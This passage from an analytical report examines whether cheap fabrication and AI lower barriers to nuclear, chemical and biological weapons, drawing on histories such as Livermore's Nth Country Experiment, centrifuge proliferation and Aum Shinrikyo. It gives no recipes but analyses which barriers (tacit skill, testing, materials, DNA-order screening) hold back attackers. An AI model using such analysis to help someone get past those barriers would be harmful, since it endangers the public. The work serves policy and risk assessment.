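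A file can therefore pass on a skill only after someone has learned it on similar equipment and chosen to share the result. Hobbyists have been doing this publicly for guns for more than a decade. No equivalent community exists for centrifuges, and a state that had worked out the process would have good reason to keep it secret.

Participants at the Berlin meeting called the nuclear risks "mostly theoretical". Printing could not compete on cost, speed, safety or performance for most of the parts that specialists had studied, and conventional methods were cheaper at the quantities most enrichment plants need. Rocket engines were the clearest exception, because printing works well for their complicated internal shapes and saves weight. Companies and government agencies were already testing and flying printed engines. Brockmann and Kelley also found that printing was far more advanced for missile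 components than for nuclear ones.

The evidence so far supports Kelley. There is no publicly known case of a country getting closer to a bomb because it could print parts. By the end of the 2010s, the known adopters of the technology were established organisations, such as the American weapons laboratories and the reactor builders of the United States, Russia, China and South Korea. They wanted replacement parts without long waits for a foundry. Computer-controlled machine tools had earlier raised similar fears, and they too had little visible effect on which countries sought the bomb.

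This is weaker evidence than the gun seizures, though. Volpe and Kroenig predicted that a programme using printers would be hard to detect, so a lack of detected programmes is partly what they would expect. The Berlin specialists had little data on what nuclear programmes were doing, and they were judging the printers of 2018. They thought large changes in manufacturing skills were unlikely within five years, a period that ended in 2023, and one of them described a goal of cutting the price of machines' integrated controls by 90% within ten years.

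Printing could also make detection easier. A workshop that prints has fewer distinctive tools to give it away, but its machines can log everything they make. Participants at the Berlin meeting discussed a continuous digital record that follows each part from design to use, and switches that disable a machine if someone moves it. These measures would help a country that wanted to prove its programme was peaceful, but would do little against a country that built its own printers.

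### The price of reading and writing DNA

DNA stores biological instructions as a long sequence of four kinds of chemical units, called bases. Sequencing machines read the order of the bases in a sample, and synthesis machines build a DNA molecule from a sequence that someone has typed into a computer.

Reading and writing DNA have both become much cheaper. The US National Human Genome Research Institute put the cost of sequencing one human genome at about $95 million in 2001 and a little over $500 in 2022, a fall of about 1.8-fold a year. The fastest fall came between 2007 and 2011, when a new generation of machines took the cost from around $7 million to under $10,000. The price of writing DNA has fallen more slowly, by about 1.3-fold a year, compared with 5- to 10-fold a year for language models. Companies charged roughly $10 per base for a synthetic gene around 2000, and the cheapest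 suppliers charged less than ten cents by the late 2010s.

Since Rob Carlson, a physicist turned biotechnology analyst, began plotting these curves in the early 2000s, people have used them as evidence that biology is becoming accessible to more people. They compare it to computing, where falling prices moved computers from a few institutions into homes. This has partly happened in biology. By the early 2020s a hobbyist could buy a kit for editing bacterial genes for $169 and a whole home laboratory for less than $2,000, and school pupils were entering gene-editing competitions. Researchers also depend less on physical samples, because they can now order a gene from its published sequence instead of having to ask another laboratory for it.

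The price of reading DNA has fallen more dramatically than the price of writing it, but is less relevant to weapons development. Cheap sequencing has filled public databases, which adds to explicit knowledge, and it helps doctors identify outbreaks. But sequencing doesn't produce DNA, so a person who wants to make something depends on the price of synthesis.

At eight cents a base, a gene of 1,500 bases costs $120, down from $15,000 at $10 a base, but that price covers only the molecule. The recipient still has to get living cells to take it up and use it, keep those cells alive, and test whether the result behaves as intended. Much of that work requires experience, and the price per base doesn't include wages or failed attempts. In the earlier formula, (*g* + *t*)/*p*, cheap synthesis lowers *g*, the cost of an attempt, but leaves *t*, the cost of testing it, and *p*, the chance of success,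 roughly unchanged. Trials with novices in real laboratories measure the remaining difficulty much more directly than DNA prices do.

### Screening orders and renting a laboratory

Most users of synthetic DNA, unlike those of guns and drones, buy it from a fairly small number of companies. Many of these companies screen their orders. Software compares the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins, a specialist reviews any worrying match, and the company checks the customer's identity and whether they have a legitimate use for the DNA. A group of the largest suppliers agreed on common screening standards in 2009.

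Screening has mostly been voluntary, and companies that don't screen can charge less. In 2024 the US government told researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen, and in May 2025 a presidential order called for a rewrite of those rules. Falling prices also make careful screening harder to afford. A hypothetical $50 specialist review would equal about 0.3% of the price of the $15,000 gene, but more than 40% of the price of the $120 gene. If buyers made DNA on their own benchtop machines, screening would have to happen inside the machine or when it is sold.

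Contract laboratories carry out experiments for paying customers, and in automated "cloud" laboratories robots follow instructions sent over the internet. Both lower a different barrier by letting customers run experiments without their own equipment or the bodily skills that Collins calls somatic. The machine that took over from the technician with golden hands removed the need for such skills in one procedure, and an automated laboratory could do so for dozens.

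They may also lower *t*, which neither printers nor cheap DNA can do. A customer who can send off a hundred variants and get back a table of measurements works somewhat like a programmer running tests. But living cells still need time to grow, and robots handle standard procedures far better than unusual ones. The customer must also know what to ask for and how to interpret the results, though a language model could help with both.

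When someone with bad intentions rents a laboratory, its staff see the request, handle the material and keep a record of the account. Renting therefore makes the work easier but harder to keep secret, much like renting computing power to run the largest open-weight models. How much harder depends on whether the laboratory examines what customers ask it to do, a practice that is less established than screening DNA orders.

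### Simple weapons and ordinary materials

The four cases mostly fit the hypothesis that cheap fabrication helps most when the weapon is simple and its materials are ordinary. Simplicity seems to matter largely because simple weapons are cheap to test.

| Case | Ordinary materials? | Cheap to test? | What limits the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed guns | Mostly, apart from ammunition | Yes | Factory-made guns are easy to get in many places |
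| Small attack drones | Yes, apart from the explosive | Yes | Jamming, pilots' skill and the need for large numbers |
| Nuclear parts | Often not | No | Fissile material, and skill that few people share |
| Synthetic DNA | Yes, since the machine makes the scarce item | No | The laboratory work after delivery |

Rocket engines are hard to design, but 3D printing still helps because the organisations that use it own test stands and can afford to destroy a few engines. Cheap fabrication can help even with a difficult product if the maker can quickly find out what went wrong. Most clandestine groups can't do that, at least for explosive or biological weapons.

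DNA fits the hypothesis least well, because a synthesiser makes the controlled item itself from chemicals that laboratories use every day. Printing has not made plutonium less scarce, and a printed gun is useless without cartridges from elsewhere. In biology, the materials barrier therefore depends more on screening than on scarcity, while testing remains expensive. Automated laboratories that made biological tests as routine as test-firing a gun would probably matter more than another tenfold fall in the price per base.

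## Nuclear weapons: what happened as the technology became easier

Nuclear weapons provide the longest test of whether cheaper technology makes weapons easier to develop. Since the first nuclear explosion in 1945, the physics has entered textbooks, and companies now sell much of the equipment that the Manhattan Project had to invent. In the 1960s President Kennedy expected 15 to 25 countries to have the bomb within about a decade, but nine have it today. The Cato Institute, an American think tank, cites his forecast as the most famous of many that were too high.

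Forecasters have also underestimated how quickly a country would build a nuclear bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first in 1949. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, recounts that at the end of the Second World War, American intelligence agencies thought 1953 was the most likely date. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the Manhattan Project, predicted it would take 20 years, and President Truman thought the Soviets would never manage it.

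### Three physicists and a library

In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, one of the two American centres for designing nuclear weapons, began secretly testing whether a country without access to classified information could design a bomb. The laboratory gave the job, known as the Nth Country Experiment, to two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates (National Security Archive, 2025). A third joined in 1965, and one of the first two left in 1966. They could use only published material and unclassified computing help, and they could communicate with their supervisors only in writing, in case a supervisor's facial expression gave them a hint.

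By December 1966, after three person-years of work, the physicists had a complete design. Livermore judged it credible, and one of its veteran designers told them the bomb would have been about as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. The physicists thought they could have finished much sooner with a simpler type of bomb, but had found the harder one more interesting.

The experiment suggests that by 1967 explicit knowledge was no longer the main barrier to designing a basic bomb. A language model that explains the same literature would lower a barrier that was already low, at least for talented specialists, but it might help others more. Asked whether any three physicists could have designed the bomb, the laboratory's James Frank said no, because these three ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

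A country needs much more than a design to build a nuclear weapon. The experimenters assumed that their imaginary country already had factories, workshops and test facilities, along with a reactor and processing plants to make plutonium. By one estimate, the plutonium facilities would cost $60 million to build, plus $10 million a year for fuel and the wages of several hundred people. In today's money that is very roughly $600 million and $100 million a year. If we assume each physicist earned $20,000 a year, the design cost $60,000 in salaries, a thousandth of the cost of building the plutonium facilities, so getting the design for free would have barely reduced the country's total cost.

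The imaginary country would also have had trouble checking the design, because a country starting from nothing would have no experienced designer to ask. The physicists believed that the design needed no explosive test, but they didn't know whether they were right until such a designer told them.

### Cheaper enrichment

Bomb material has since become cheaper to make, because centrifuges have made uranium enrichment much less demanding. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes a comparison by Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and former State Department adviser. The wartime enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, employed about 12,000 people at its peak. By the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that enriched enough uranium for one bomb a year. Such a plant might have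 cost as little as $20 million in 2014. The two plants aren't equivalent, since the Americans were in a hurry and wanted more than one bomb a year, but the difference in staff is still enormous.

*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) concludes that nearly every state could now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or export-controlled goods. It draws on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on formerly secret American and British government studies. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with "only a minimum of technical and human resources". In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, gives a slightly different count, saying that 13 of the twenty countries built enrichment facilities with no outside help.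 Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that technology had gradually stopped being a barrier in the 1970s and 1980s.

This is the best nuclear evidence for the claim, because the cost and access steps both seem to hold for the scarcest ingredient. But Kemp counted countries that developed centrifuges, and many of them, including Italy and Sweden, never built a bomb. The twenty countries also chose to try, probably in part because they already had suitable engineers, and some were developing civilian fuel and had no need for secrecy. Any estimate of what nearly all other states could do in secret therefore depends partly on judgement.

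Kemp wants governments to rely less on controlling technology and more on changing the reasons states want nuclear weapons. Kemp would still keep some controls, because they make it harder to build high-performance centrifuges or take other routes to the bomb. Controls also force a country to solve its own technical problems, which is a serious obstacle if it manages research badly. Kemp names Libya, and possibly Iraq, as countries held back by their own institutions.

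### Rebuilding a known design

Kemp's study is mainly about making the material, while MacKenzie and Spinardi studied what it takes to turn that material into a weapon. Their evidence, which also appears in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, suggests that written knowledge is not enough, because a country with a detailed description of a working bomb does not finish much sooner than the people who invented it.

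| Programme | Head start | Start to first test | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | None | 1942–1945 | About 3,000 technical staff at Los Alamos |
| Soviet Union | A spy's detailed description of the American bomb | 1945–1949 | Many times the 70 first requested for weapon design |
| Britain | More than 20 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos | 1947–1952 | More than 5,000, over 1,000 of them on the weapon |
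| France | No known design to copy | 1955–1960 | More than 750 in 1957, tripling within two years |
| China | Soviet training and some papers left behind | About 1955–1964 | Several hundred thousand, including uranium prospectors |

The staff figures cover different parts of each programme, so they are not directly comparable. Soviet and British planners both badly underestimated the work. Soviet officials asked the leader of the bomb project, Yuli Khariton, why he needed as many as 70 people. Britain's first plan for a post-war atomic research establishment had fewer than 400 staff. The British scientists wrote a manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating the Americans' work, but they had to solve many of the practical problems again and ended up with a different design.

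Pakistan reportedly received a complete bomb design that China had already tested, but still needed several years to master part of it. Dennis thinks the design sped Pakistan up very little. In the United States, Livermore had access to Los Alamos's written knowledge when it opened in 1952, but its first two tests failed and its first success came in 1955. But Livermore was deliberately trying something new, so its failures are poor evidence of how hard it is to copy an existing design.

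The programmes' timelines are weaker evidence than they first appear, as MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge. Every foreign programme had to make its own material as well as design a weapon, so nobody knows how long the design alone would have taken. It is also unclear how long the Soviet Union would have taken without the spy's description. It was building an entire atomic industry in a country devastated by war, so four years may have been fast. Britain, France, China and the Soviet Union all succeeded with their first test, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that crucial skills pass only from person to person.

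Later programmes also had better tools. A country can now buy computers and software for calculations that once took teams of people, and some of the special equipment that earlier programmes had to make themselves. MacKenzie and Spinardi use Iraq to argue that such tools are not enough. Iraq had money, a large scientific workforce, plenty of computing power and equipment from companies in several Western countries, but it still had no bomb when the Gulf War stopped its programme in 1991. Inspectors found that a lack of skilled people had slowed both the production of material and the design of the weapon.

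Iraq's programme stalled despite having better tools, which shows that buying equipment doesn't replace skilled people. It doesn't show that Iraq would have failed if others had left it alone, so it is weaker evidence against the transfer step than it first appears. Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, which forced the programme onto a harder route. The programme may also have run out of time. MacKenzie and Spinardi date it from the mid-1970s, but other researchers date the dedicated effort from 1982, which would have given Iraq nine years before the 1991 war, about as long as China had needed to succeed.

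### More failures and longer projects

In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, the political scientist Jacques Hymans compares 17 nuclear weapons projects, including Iraq's. He includes only states thought to have decided to get the bomb, not those that merely explored the idea. He measures each project's length from that decision to the first successful test, the first usable weapon or the end of the attempt.

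| Projects begun | Number | Succeeded | Average time to success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1970 | 7 | 7 | About 7 years |
| 1970 to 2010 | 10 | 3, with Iran unresolved | About 17 years |

Later nuclear weapons projects succeeded less often and took longer on average, the opposite of what we would expect if bombs had become easier for states to build. The first seven of the 17 projects all succeeded, but only three of the last ten did. Chance could explain this difference, but probably does not. If the ten successes had been spread randomly among the 17 projects, the probability that the first seven would all succeed would be about 1 in 160. The increase in average time is less certain because it rests on only three later successes, which varied widely: South Africa took five years, Pakistan 18 and North Korea 29.

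The kinds of states that tried to build nuclear weapons also changed. Most early projects belonged to great powers or countries with strong science. In a hypothetical example, better technology raises strong states' chance of success from 90% to 95% and weak states' chance from 10% to 30%. If only strong states tried at first and only weak ones tried later, the success rate would fall from 90% to 30%, even though building a bomb had become easier for both groups. A falling success rate could therefore mean that more countries think they can build a bomb.

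Hymans finds that states' economic resources explain only part of the pattern. China, for example, was very poor when it succeeded. Most of the later states also had years of experience with a research reactor before they decided to build a bomb, while the first three nuclear powers began when the whole field was new.

The figures also count a project as a failure whether the government changed its mind or the engineers gave up. Alexander Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College, attributes Brazil's limited effort largely to weak motivation, although Hymans lists it as a dedicated project. The later record is still evidence against any simple link between better technology and faster bomb development, but it can't show how much harder or easier the engineering has become.

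The number of countries able to build nuclear weapons keeps growing, but very few new ones have built them. Montgomery starts from this puzzle, which Hymans raised in an earlier book, and argues in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that a technology must get past four stages before it changes which countries have nuclear weapons. A country must obtain the technology, get it working and fit it into a larger programme, and other countries must then fail to undo the result.

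Montgomery's main example is the network run by A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Khan had stolen a European company's incomplete plans for a design it had abandoned. Pakistan then gave up work on a simpler machine. Kemp estimates that Pakistan took six years to complete its eventual design, while countries that developed simple centrifuges themselves took two years on average. Khan's customers inherited the same problems. They also bought the same parts, so intelligence agencies learned what to look for. In 2003 the agencies tracked a shipment from the factory and intercepted it on its way to Libya.

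Montgomery concludes that the spread of centrifuges slowed proliferation. That may be true of Libya, but it seems too strong as a general claim, because centrifuges can delay a weapons programme by years and still advance it. The countries that took two years may have been better organised than Pakistan, and Pakistan did get the bomb. North Korea used a version of the technology to enlarge its stockpile, and Jenkins reports that Iran had 19,000 centrifuges by 2014.

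Montgomery expects AI and 3D printing to have a small net effect. AI could speed up the design of centrifuge parts, but it could also help analysts find the sites that make them. This reasoning depends on other countries noticing a new route to the bomb and closing it, as they did when they tightened export controls after discovering Iraq's programme and Khan's network. In both cases, the secret work had gone on for years before they reacted.

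### Why so few states have the bomb

More countries could build nuclear weapons than have built them, and the difference seems to come mostly from motive. Japan, Switzerland, Sweden, Australia and West Germany all explored nuclear weapons, and Montgomery thinks they went no further mainly because they had no clear reason to. Kemp points to the trade and security ties that a country would endanger by building a bomb. Hymans (2006) instead emphasises how leaders see their nation's identity, and gives less weight to outside constraints.

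The effect of treaties is harder to assess. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, most countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. Jenkins counted only nine members known or suspected to have done secret nuclear work after joining, and says that all but Iraq and Syria gave it up well short of a weapon. North Korea doesn't fit this account, since it joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Countries that don't want the bomb also lose little by signing, so part of the treaty's good record may be due to members that wouldn't have sought one anyway.

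A lack of motive explains why few states tried to build nuclear weapons, but committed states also often failed, in some cases because other countries detected their programs. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment sites in June 2025. Kemp thinks a secret centrifuge plant would be extremely hard to find, so detection could become less effective if more countries use centrifuges.

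Hymans puts more weight on poor management. Building a bomb takes scientists and engineers years of careful work, and leaders in states with weak institutions tend to interfere with them. Hymans contrasts these states with China, where Mao made the bomb a high priority and Nie Rongzhen, a capable manager, was free to run the project. Yugoslavia's Tito ordered a bomb in 1974 and never got one. A 2013 review from the Carnegie Endowment accepts that good management matters, but calls Hymans's attempt at a general theory of project efficiency "far more ambitious".

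*Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, published in War on the Rocks, argues that both rulers weakened state institutions to protect their own power, which left Iraq and Libya less able to manage complicated technical projects. But Pakistan and North Korea built nuclear weapons despite serious obstacles, so bad management may delay a determined state more often than it stops one.

The difficulty of making fissile material helps explain why the other restraints have had so much effect. A state that must make its own needs a plant, a trained staff and usually several years. In that time its leaders may change their minds, its managers may make mistakes and its rivals may notice. A state that could buy enough material would avoid much of this, even if the weapon were no easier to design and build.

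### What the record implies for non-state actors

The economist Thomas Schelling predicted in the early 1980s that an organisation other than a government might acquire a few nuclear weapons that decade or, failing that, in the 1990s. Hymans also mentions a 1992 claim by the thriller writer Tom Clancy that a rich enough individual could build a hydrogen bomb in five to ten years. No non-state actor is publicly known to have built a nuclear weapon.

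This is weaker evidence than it seems of how hard the task is, since few groups are known to have made a serious attempt. But the restraints that seem to work best on states can't explain it. A terrorist group has no trade agreements, alliances or seat at the United Nations to lose. It may have no territory for a victim to retaliate against, and it may want the condemnation that a government would fear. If enrichment becomes easier, a group that already wants a bomb will be closer to getting one, while most states will still have reasons not to build one.

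Groups do have to overcome the material and organisational barriers, usually with far fewer resources than a state. A rich group could afford Kemp's $20 million plant, but it would also need uranium, a few dozen reliable technicians and somewhere to work undisturbed for years. A group that governed territory, as the Islamic State did, might come closest to meeting these needs, though its enemies would have strong reason to bomb the site. Most analysts therefore assume that terrorists would have to buy or steal the fissile material.

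The history of state programmes may be a poor guide to what a terrorist group could do, because states wanted dependable weapons that they could develop into an arsenal, while a group might settle for one crude device. MacKenzie and Spinardi say in their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that they found nothing to rule out someone putting a crude device together fairly quickly by taking short cuts. Robert Selden, one of the three Livermore physicists, said after the attacks of September 2001 that a terrorist group with great technical skill and a lot of resources could do it.

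Neither statement means that an untrained group could do the same. But if a skilled group could, tracking and guarding existing plutonium and enriched uranium matters more than restricting information about bombs. That protection works whatever the group's aims, and it would still work if the group could get answers to all its physics questions from a language model.

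## Chemical and biological weapons: what past groups and states could not do

Chemical and biological weapons don't require an enrichment plant, and much of the equipment for making them has ordinary uses in medicine and industry, so scarcity restrains these programmes less than it did nuclear ones. Even so, most known biological weapons programmes failed. In *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that analysts keep overrating such programmes because they learned from nuclear weapons to count materials and machines. The histories of these programmes are the best evidence of what analysts overlook.

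### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese cult that grew out of a yoga studio Shoko Asahara opened in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, about two dozen properties there and offices in three other countries, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. Estimates of its assets range from $300 million to $1 billion. Asahara had been predicting an apocalypse since 1985. In 1990 the cult spent millions of dollars on parliamentary elections and won hardly any votes. This humiliation seems to have persuaded him to try to start the apocalypse himself.

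The best published investigation is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011). Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, led a team that interviewed and wrote to former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row. Japanese investigators had concentrated on the chemical weapons, which had killed people. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the research, says that apparently nobody had questioned the leaders in detail about the biological weapons.

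The cult had educated staff, but not quite in the right fields. The head of the biological programme had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had pursued doctoral studies in virology, but the cult chose to work with bacteria. Another senior member was a medical doctor. About a dozen members of Asahara's inner circle carried out the attacks. Ordinary members helped staff the facilities, probably often without knowing what they were for.

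The biological work began in 1990 and resumed in 1992. The cult attempted several attacks, but nobody is known to have fallen ill, not even members who accidentally exposed themselves. Bleek thinks the most likely explanation is that the cult never obtained a dangerous starting material. It had avoided legitimate suppliers, presumably because it feared that police could trace a purchase. Bleek adds that even with such a material, the cult would probably have failed at one of several later stages.

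Poor management added to the cult's difficulties. It rarely stayed with a technical problem for long, and it also prospected for uranium in Australia, researched earthquake machines and bought a Russian military helicopter. In 1990 an animal test showed that its first biological product was harmless, but the cult went ahead with the attacks anyway. Senior members exaggerated their projects' progress to please Asahara, according to *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a news report reproduced by CNAS, the Washington think tank that published the investigation.

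The cult's fear of the police set back its weapons work more than police action did. CNAS describes law enforcement as "remarkably lax", but says occasional police actions made the cult shelve the work several times. In autumn 1990, for example, police arrested three leaders for buying land fraudulently. The police didn't know the cult was building a chemical weapons plant on that land, but the cult expected a raid and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities.

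The chemical programme ran alongside the biological one and eventually replaced it. Cult members released a nerve agent in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing 20 people in total. Zanders (2016), in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, puts the number injured in Tokyo at more than 5,500, while Ackerman and Jacome (2018), in *WMD Terrorism*, put it at more than 1,000. According to a footnote in the second article, about 5,500 people went to medical facilities, but doctors classed 4,400 of them as worried and unharmed, which accounts for most of the difference.

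Police raided the cult's buildings two days after the subway attack and arrested Asahara in May. The cult had taken a decade to build, but its weapons programme ended within weeks of its first large success. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline* reports that between 80% and 90% of the members left.

### Why both sides cite the same cult

Muir (1999), in *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, took the Aum Shinrikyo case as evidence that making chemical and biological agents is "not beyond the capabilities of non-state groups". Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, pointed to the cult's money, dedication and staff, and concluded that biological weapons may be far harder for terrorists to make than many people had claimed.

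They disagree less than they seem to, because the cult's chemical programme worked and its biological one didn't. Danzig's explanation is that a properly trained chemist can follow written instructions, but growing bacteria takes a feel for the work that people get only in a laboratory. Explicit knowledge therefore took the cult much further in chemistry than in biology.

Even the cult's successful chemical attacks killed only twenty people, though it had a lot of money and five years to spend it. Ackerman and Jacome do not count the subway attack as a clear case of mass destruction. But Danzig and colleagues judge that the chemical programme was more capable than that attack suggested, so the death toll probably understates what the cult could have done.

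Bleek thinks the cult's failure at biology owed as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the task. That weakens the sceptics' inference that poorer groups have little chance if such a rich one failed. A smaller group that hired the right specialist and believed its own test results might get further with fewer resources. A single case can't show how much of the failure was due to the difficulty of biology and how much to Asahara's leadership.

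### Secrecy and hierarchy in state programmes

In the article *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argued that information and expertise do not guarantee a biological weapon, because success also depends on how a programme organises and manages its people. She developed the article into a book comparing five programmes, drawing on interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016) contains four reviews of the book and her reply.

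| Programme | Main advantages | What held it back | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Scientists from leading universities, almost 30 years | Low priority, repeated reorganisation, poor coordination | Weapons that did not suit the military |
| Soviet Union | Huge resources, a long research tradition | Secrecy, scattered sites, political interference, faked results | Weapons, but not the advanced ones it wanted |
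| Iraq | State funding, some able scientists | Loyalists replaced specialists, violent interference | No working weapon |
| South Africa | State funding, little political interference | A director who used the programme for personal gain | No mass-casualty weapon |
| Aum Shinrikyo | Money, stability, educated members | The wrong specialists, secrecy, flattery of the leader | No working weapon |

Learning took years even in the strong programmes. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told Hear This Idea that veterans of the American programme thought they had needed about two decades to understand their materials well enough. In the 1970s the Soviet Union staffed a new centre with some of its best virologists and had experienced weapons scientists from another site train them. The virologists still spent five years learning before they were ready for weapons work.

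Secrecy slows this learning. To limit what a spy or defector could reveal, managers divide the work among separate teams and tell each team as little as possible. A scientist who gets stuck may then not know that someone elsewhere in the programme has already solved the problem. Managers also prefer people they trust to people who know the subject. At one point a dentist ran a South African facility because he was loyal to the programme's director. Unqualified managers may then add more secrecy to hide their failures. Groups can also lose know-how when they move for safety. Philip Egert, one of the reviewers, says this happened to Aum when it moved its work from Tokyo to the Mount Fuji area.

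Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons, seriously hampered weapons programmes by forcing them into hiding, even though it has no inspectors and critics often call it ineffective for that reason. The Soviet programme grew enormously after the treaty, but in its last 20 years it failed to produce the genetically engineered weapons it was meant to develop.

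Jacques Hymans, whose study of nuclear projects was discussed earlier, reviewed the book warmly but found two weaknesses. First, it never clearly says what counts as success. An army wants a weapon that is predictable and spares its own troops, but a terrorist may care about neither. Hymans thinks the 1979 accidental leak from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk might have killed tens of thousands in different weather, yet the book treats that weapon as still unfinished at the time. Second, if Soviet management was as bad as the book claims, it is hard to see how the programme achieved anything. Hymans suggests that the programme's size and confusion may have helped scientists hide from Moscow.

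Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that she did define success, though only in a footnote, as a weapon that causes mass casualties when used. She calls the leak an accident involving an agent still in development, and credits Soviet progress to a few directors and officials who worked around the system. Her reply answers the second objection better than the first. A programme can fall short of military requirements and still be able to cause a catastrophe, so the time states took to satisfy their armies is probably longer than a less demanding group would need.

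The interviewer at Hear This Idea suggested to her that Iraq, South Africa and Aum were all badly run, and that the next group might have a better manager. She replied that secrecy would push even a good manager to favour loyal staff and divide teams. Some groups outside the law have still managed impressive engineering. Ackerman and Jacome cite the Provisional IRA's home-made mortars and the submarines that Colombia's FARC guerrillas built in jungle bases. They attribute such successes to sustained resources, access to expertise, a safe haven and a culture that values learning. Both groups could also see quickly whether a mortar fired or a boat floated, while biological programmes rarely get such quick feedback.

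### How rarely motive and skill meet

Very few groups have met those conditions and also wanted to kill on a huge scale. Ackerman and Jacome use a University of Maryland database that lists 517 cases from 1990 to 2016 in which non-state actors pursued or tried to use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Of these, 400 involved chemical agents and 107 involved biological agents. None was unequivocally an attack with a weapon of mass destruction.

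Most terrorists copy methods that already work. Explosives are cheap and familiar, and the attacker can choose the day they go off. Egert argues that this comparison alone would deter many groups from starting a biological programme that might produce nothing for years. A minority try something unconventional, and even fewer have had any success.

The rogue states and terrorist groups that most want these weapons may also be the least likely to succeed. Hymans attributes this to their routine violations of the norms of scientific work. But one person sometimes has both the motive and the skill. In 2001 someone posted letters containing a deadly bacterium to American news organisations and two senators, killing five people and making 17 seriously ill. Investigators concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army laboratory, who became a suspect only about five years later.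 Ivins already had the training, the materials and a legitimate reason to handle them, so almost none of the usual barriers applied.

The counter-argument, based on the same figures, is that a long record of few attacks offers limited comfort if skill was what would-be attackers lacked. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 people want to cause mass death and one in 10,000 of them has the skill. The expected number of skilled people in that group is 0.1, so most likely there is nobody. If better tools raise the share to one in 500, the expected number is two, although no one has become more violent. The risk depends on skill among people who want mass killing, which may rise more slowly than skill in the general population if those people are impatient, secretive or bad at working with others.

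A group's motive to seek these weapons can also change. Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's deputy leader, wrote that the group became interested in biological weapons because "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly warning how easy they were to make. After his failures, Asahara suspected that the Americans had spread such warnings to waste terrorists' time. Ackerman and Jacome expect a first successful attack to inspire imitators, as happened with attack drones, which several jihadist groups took up.

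*Small Groups, Big Weapons*, written in April 2020 by the US Army officers Hummel and Burpo, forecast that an undergraduate with little laboratory experience would probably be able to develop a biological weapon with commercial kits within five to ten years. Five years have passed without a publicly known case, though the forecast was about ability, not attacks. As evidence that the threshold was already falling, the paper cited 76 chemical attacks in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2017, when the Islamic State was using such weapons. But the Islamic State held territory, so these attacks show little about what small groups can do.

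### Which failures better information could have fixed

Nobody can rerun these programmes with a language model. The last column of this table is therefore inference from the recorded causes of failure.

| Recorded failure | Main barrier | Would better information have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Aum's chief biologist had trained in another field | Knowledge, both kinds | Partly, with the written part |
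| Aum avoided legitimate suppliers | Materials and secrecy | Very little |
| Aum ignored a failed test, and its leaders exaggerated progress | Organisation | Very little, since it already had the result |
| Aum dismantled its facilities after unrelated arrests | Secrecy | No |
| Iraq and South Africa chose loyalty over competence | Organisation | Partly, if a model replaced some missing expertise |
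| Soviet teams could not consult one another | Organisation and secrecy | Partly, where the answer was already in writing |
| American and Soviet scientists needed years of practice | Tacit knowledge | Uncertain |

Today's tools may differ most from those of the past in the row on loyalty. A secret programme has had to choose between specialists who might talk and trusted people who don't know the subject. An open-weight model on a private computer can give advice on most sciences without outsiders seeing the questions. If its advice is good enough, a leader could keep the loyal staff and lose less competence. A smaller team would also have fewer internal divisions that stop knowledge from being shared.

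Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that the advice would be good enough for untrained users. She says that new laboratory tools usually bring new problems, and that it takes experience to tell whether the tool or the user is at fault. Libya had nobody who could use the centrifuge technology it bought, and inspectors later found it still in its crates. When asked whether a machine could examine cells and determine if they were healthy, she doubted it, because she thought a person would always have to be involved at some stage. That is a prediction about what AI can do, and evidence from past programmes can't settle it.

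The years of practice are also hard to interpret. The Americans had no earlier programme to learn from, so they spent part of their two decades discovering things that are now published. The Soviet virologists are a better guide to what people still have to learn through practice. They had first-rate training and expert teachers working beside them, which is more help than a chatbot offers, and they still needed five years. But they were preparing for a large military programme, and a group planning one crude attack might not need to learn as much.

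Information would have helped least with leaders' fear of discovery and followers' flattery. Asahara could have asked a model whether his followers' claims were plausible, but the cult had seen its own product fail and used it anyway. A nervous leader might even stop work more often after asking a good adviser to list everything that could expose the group.

### What the record leaves out

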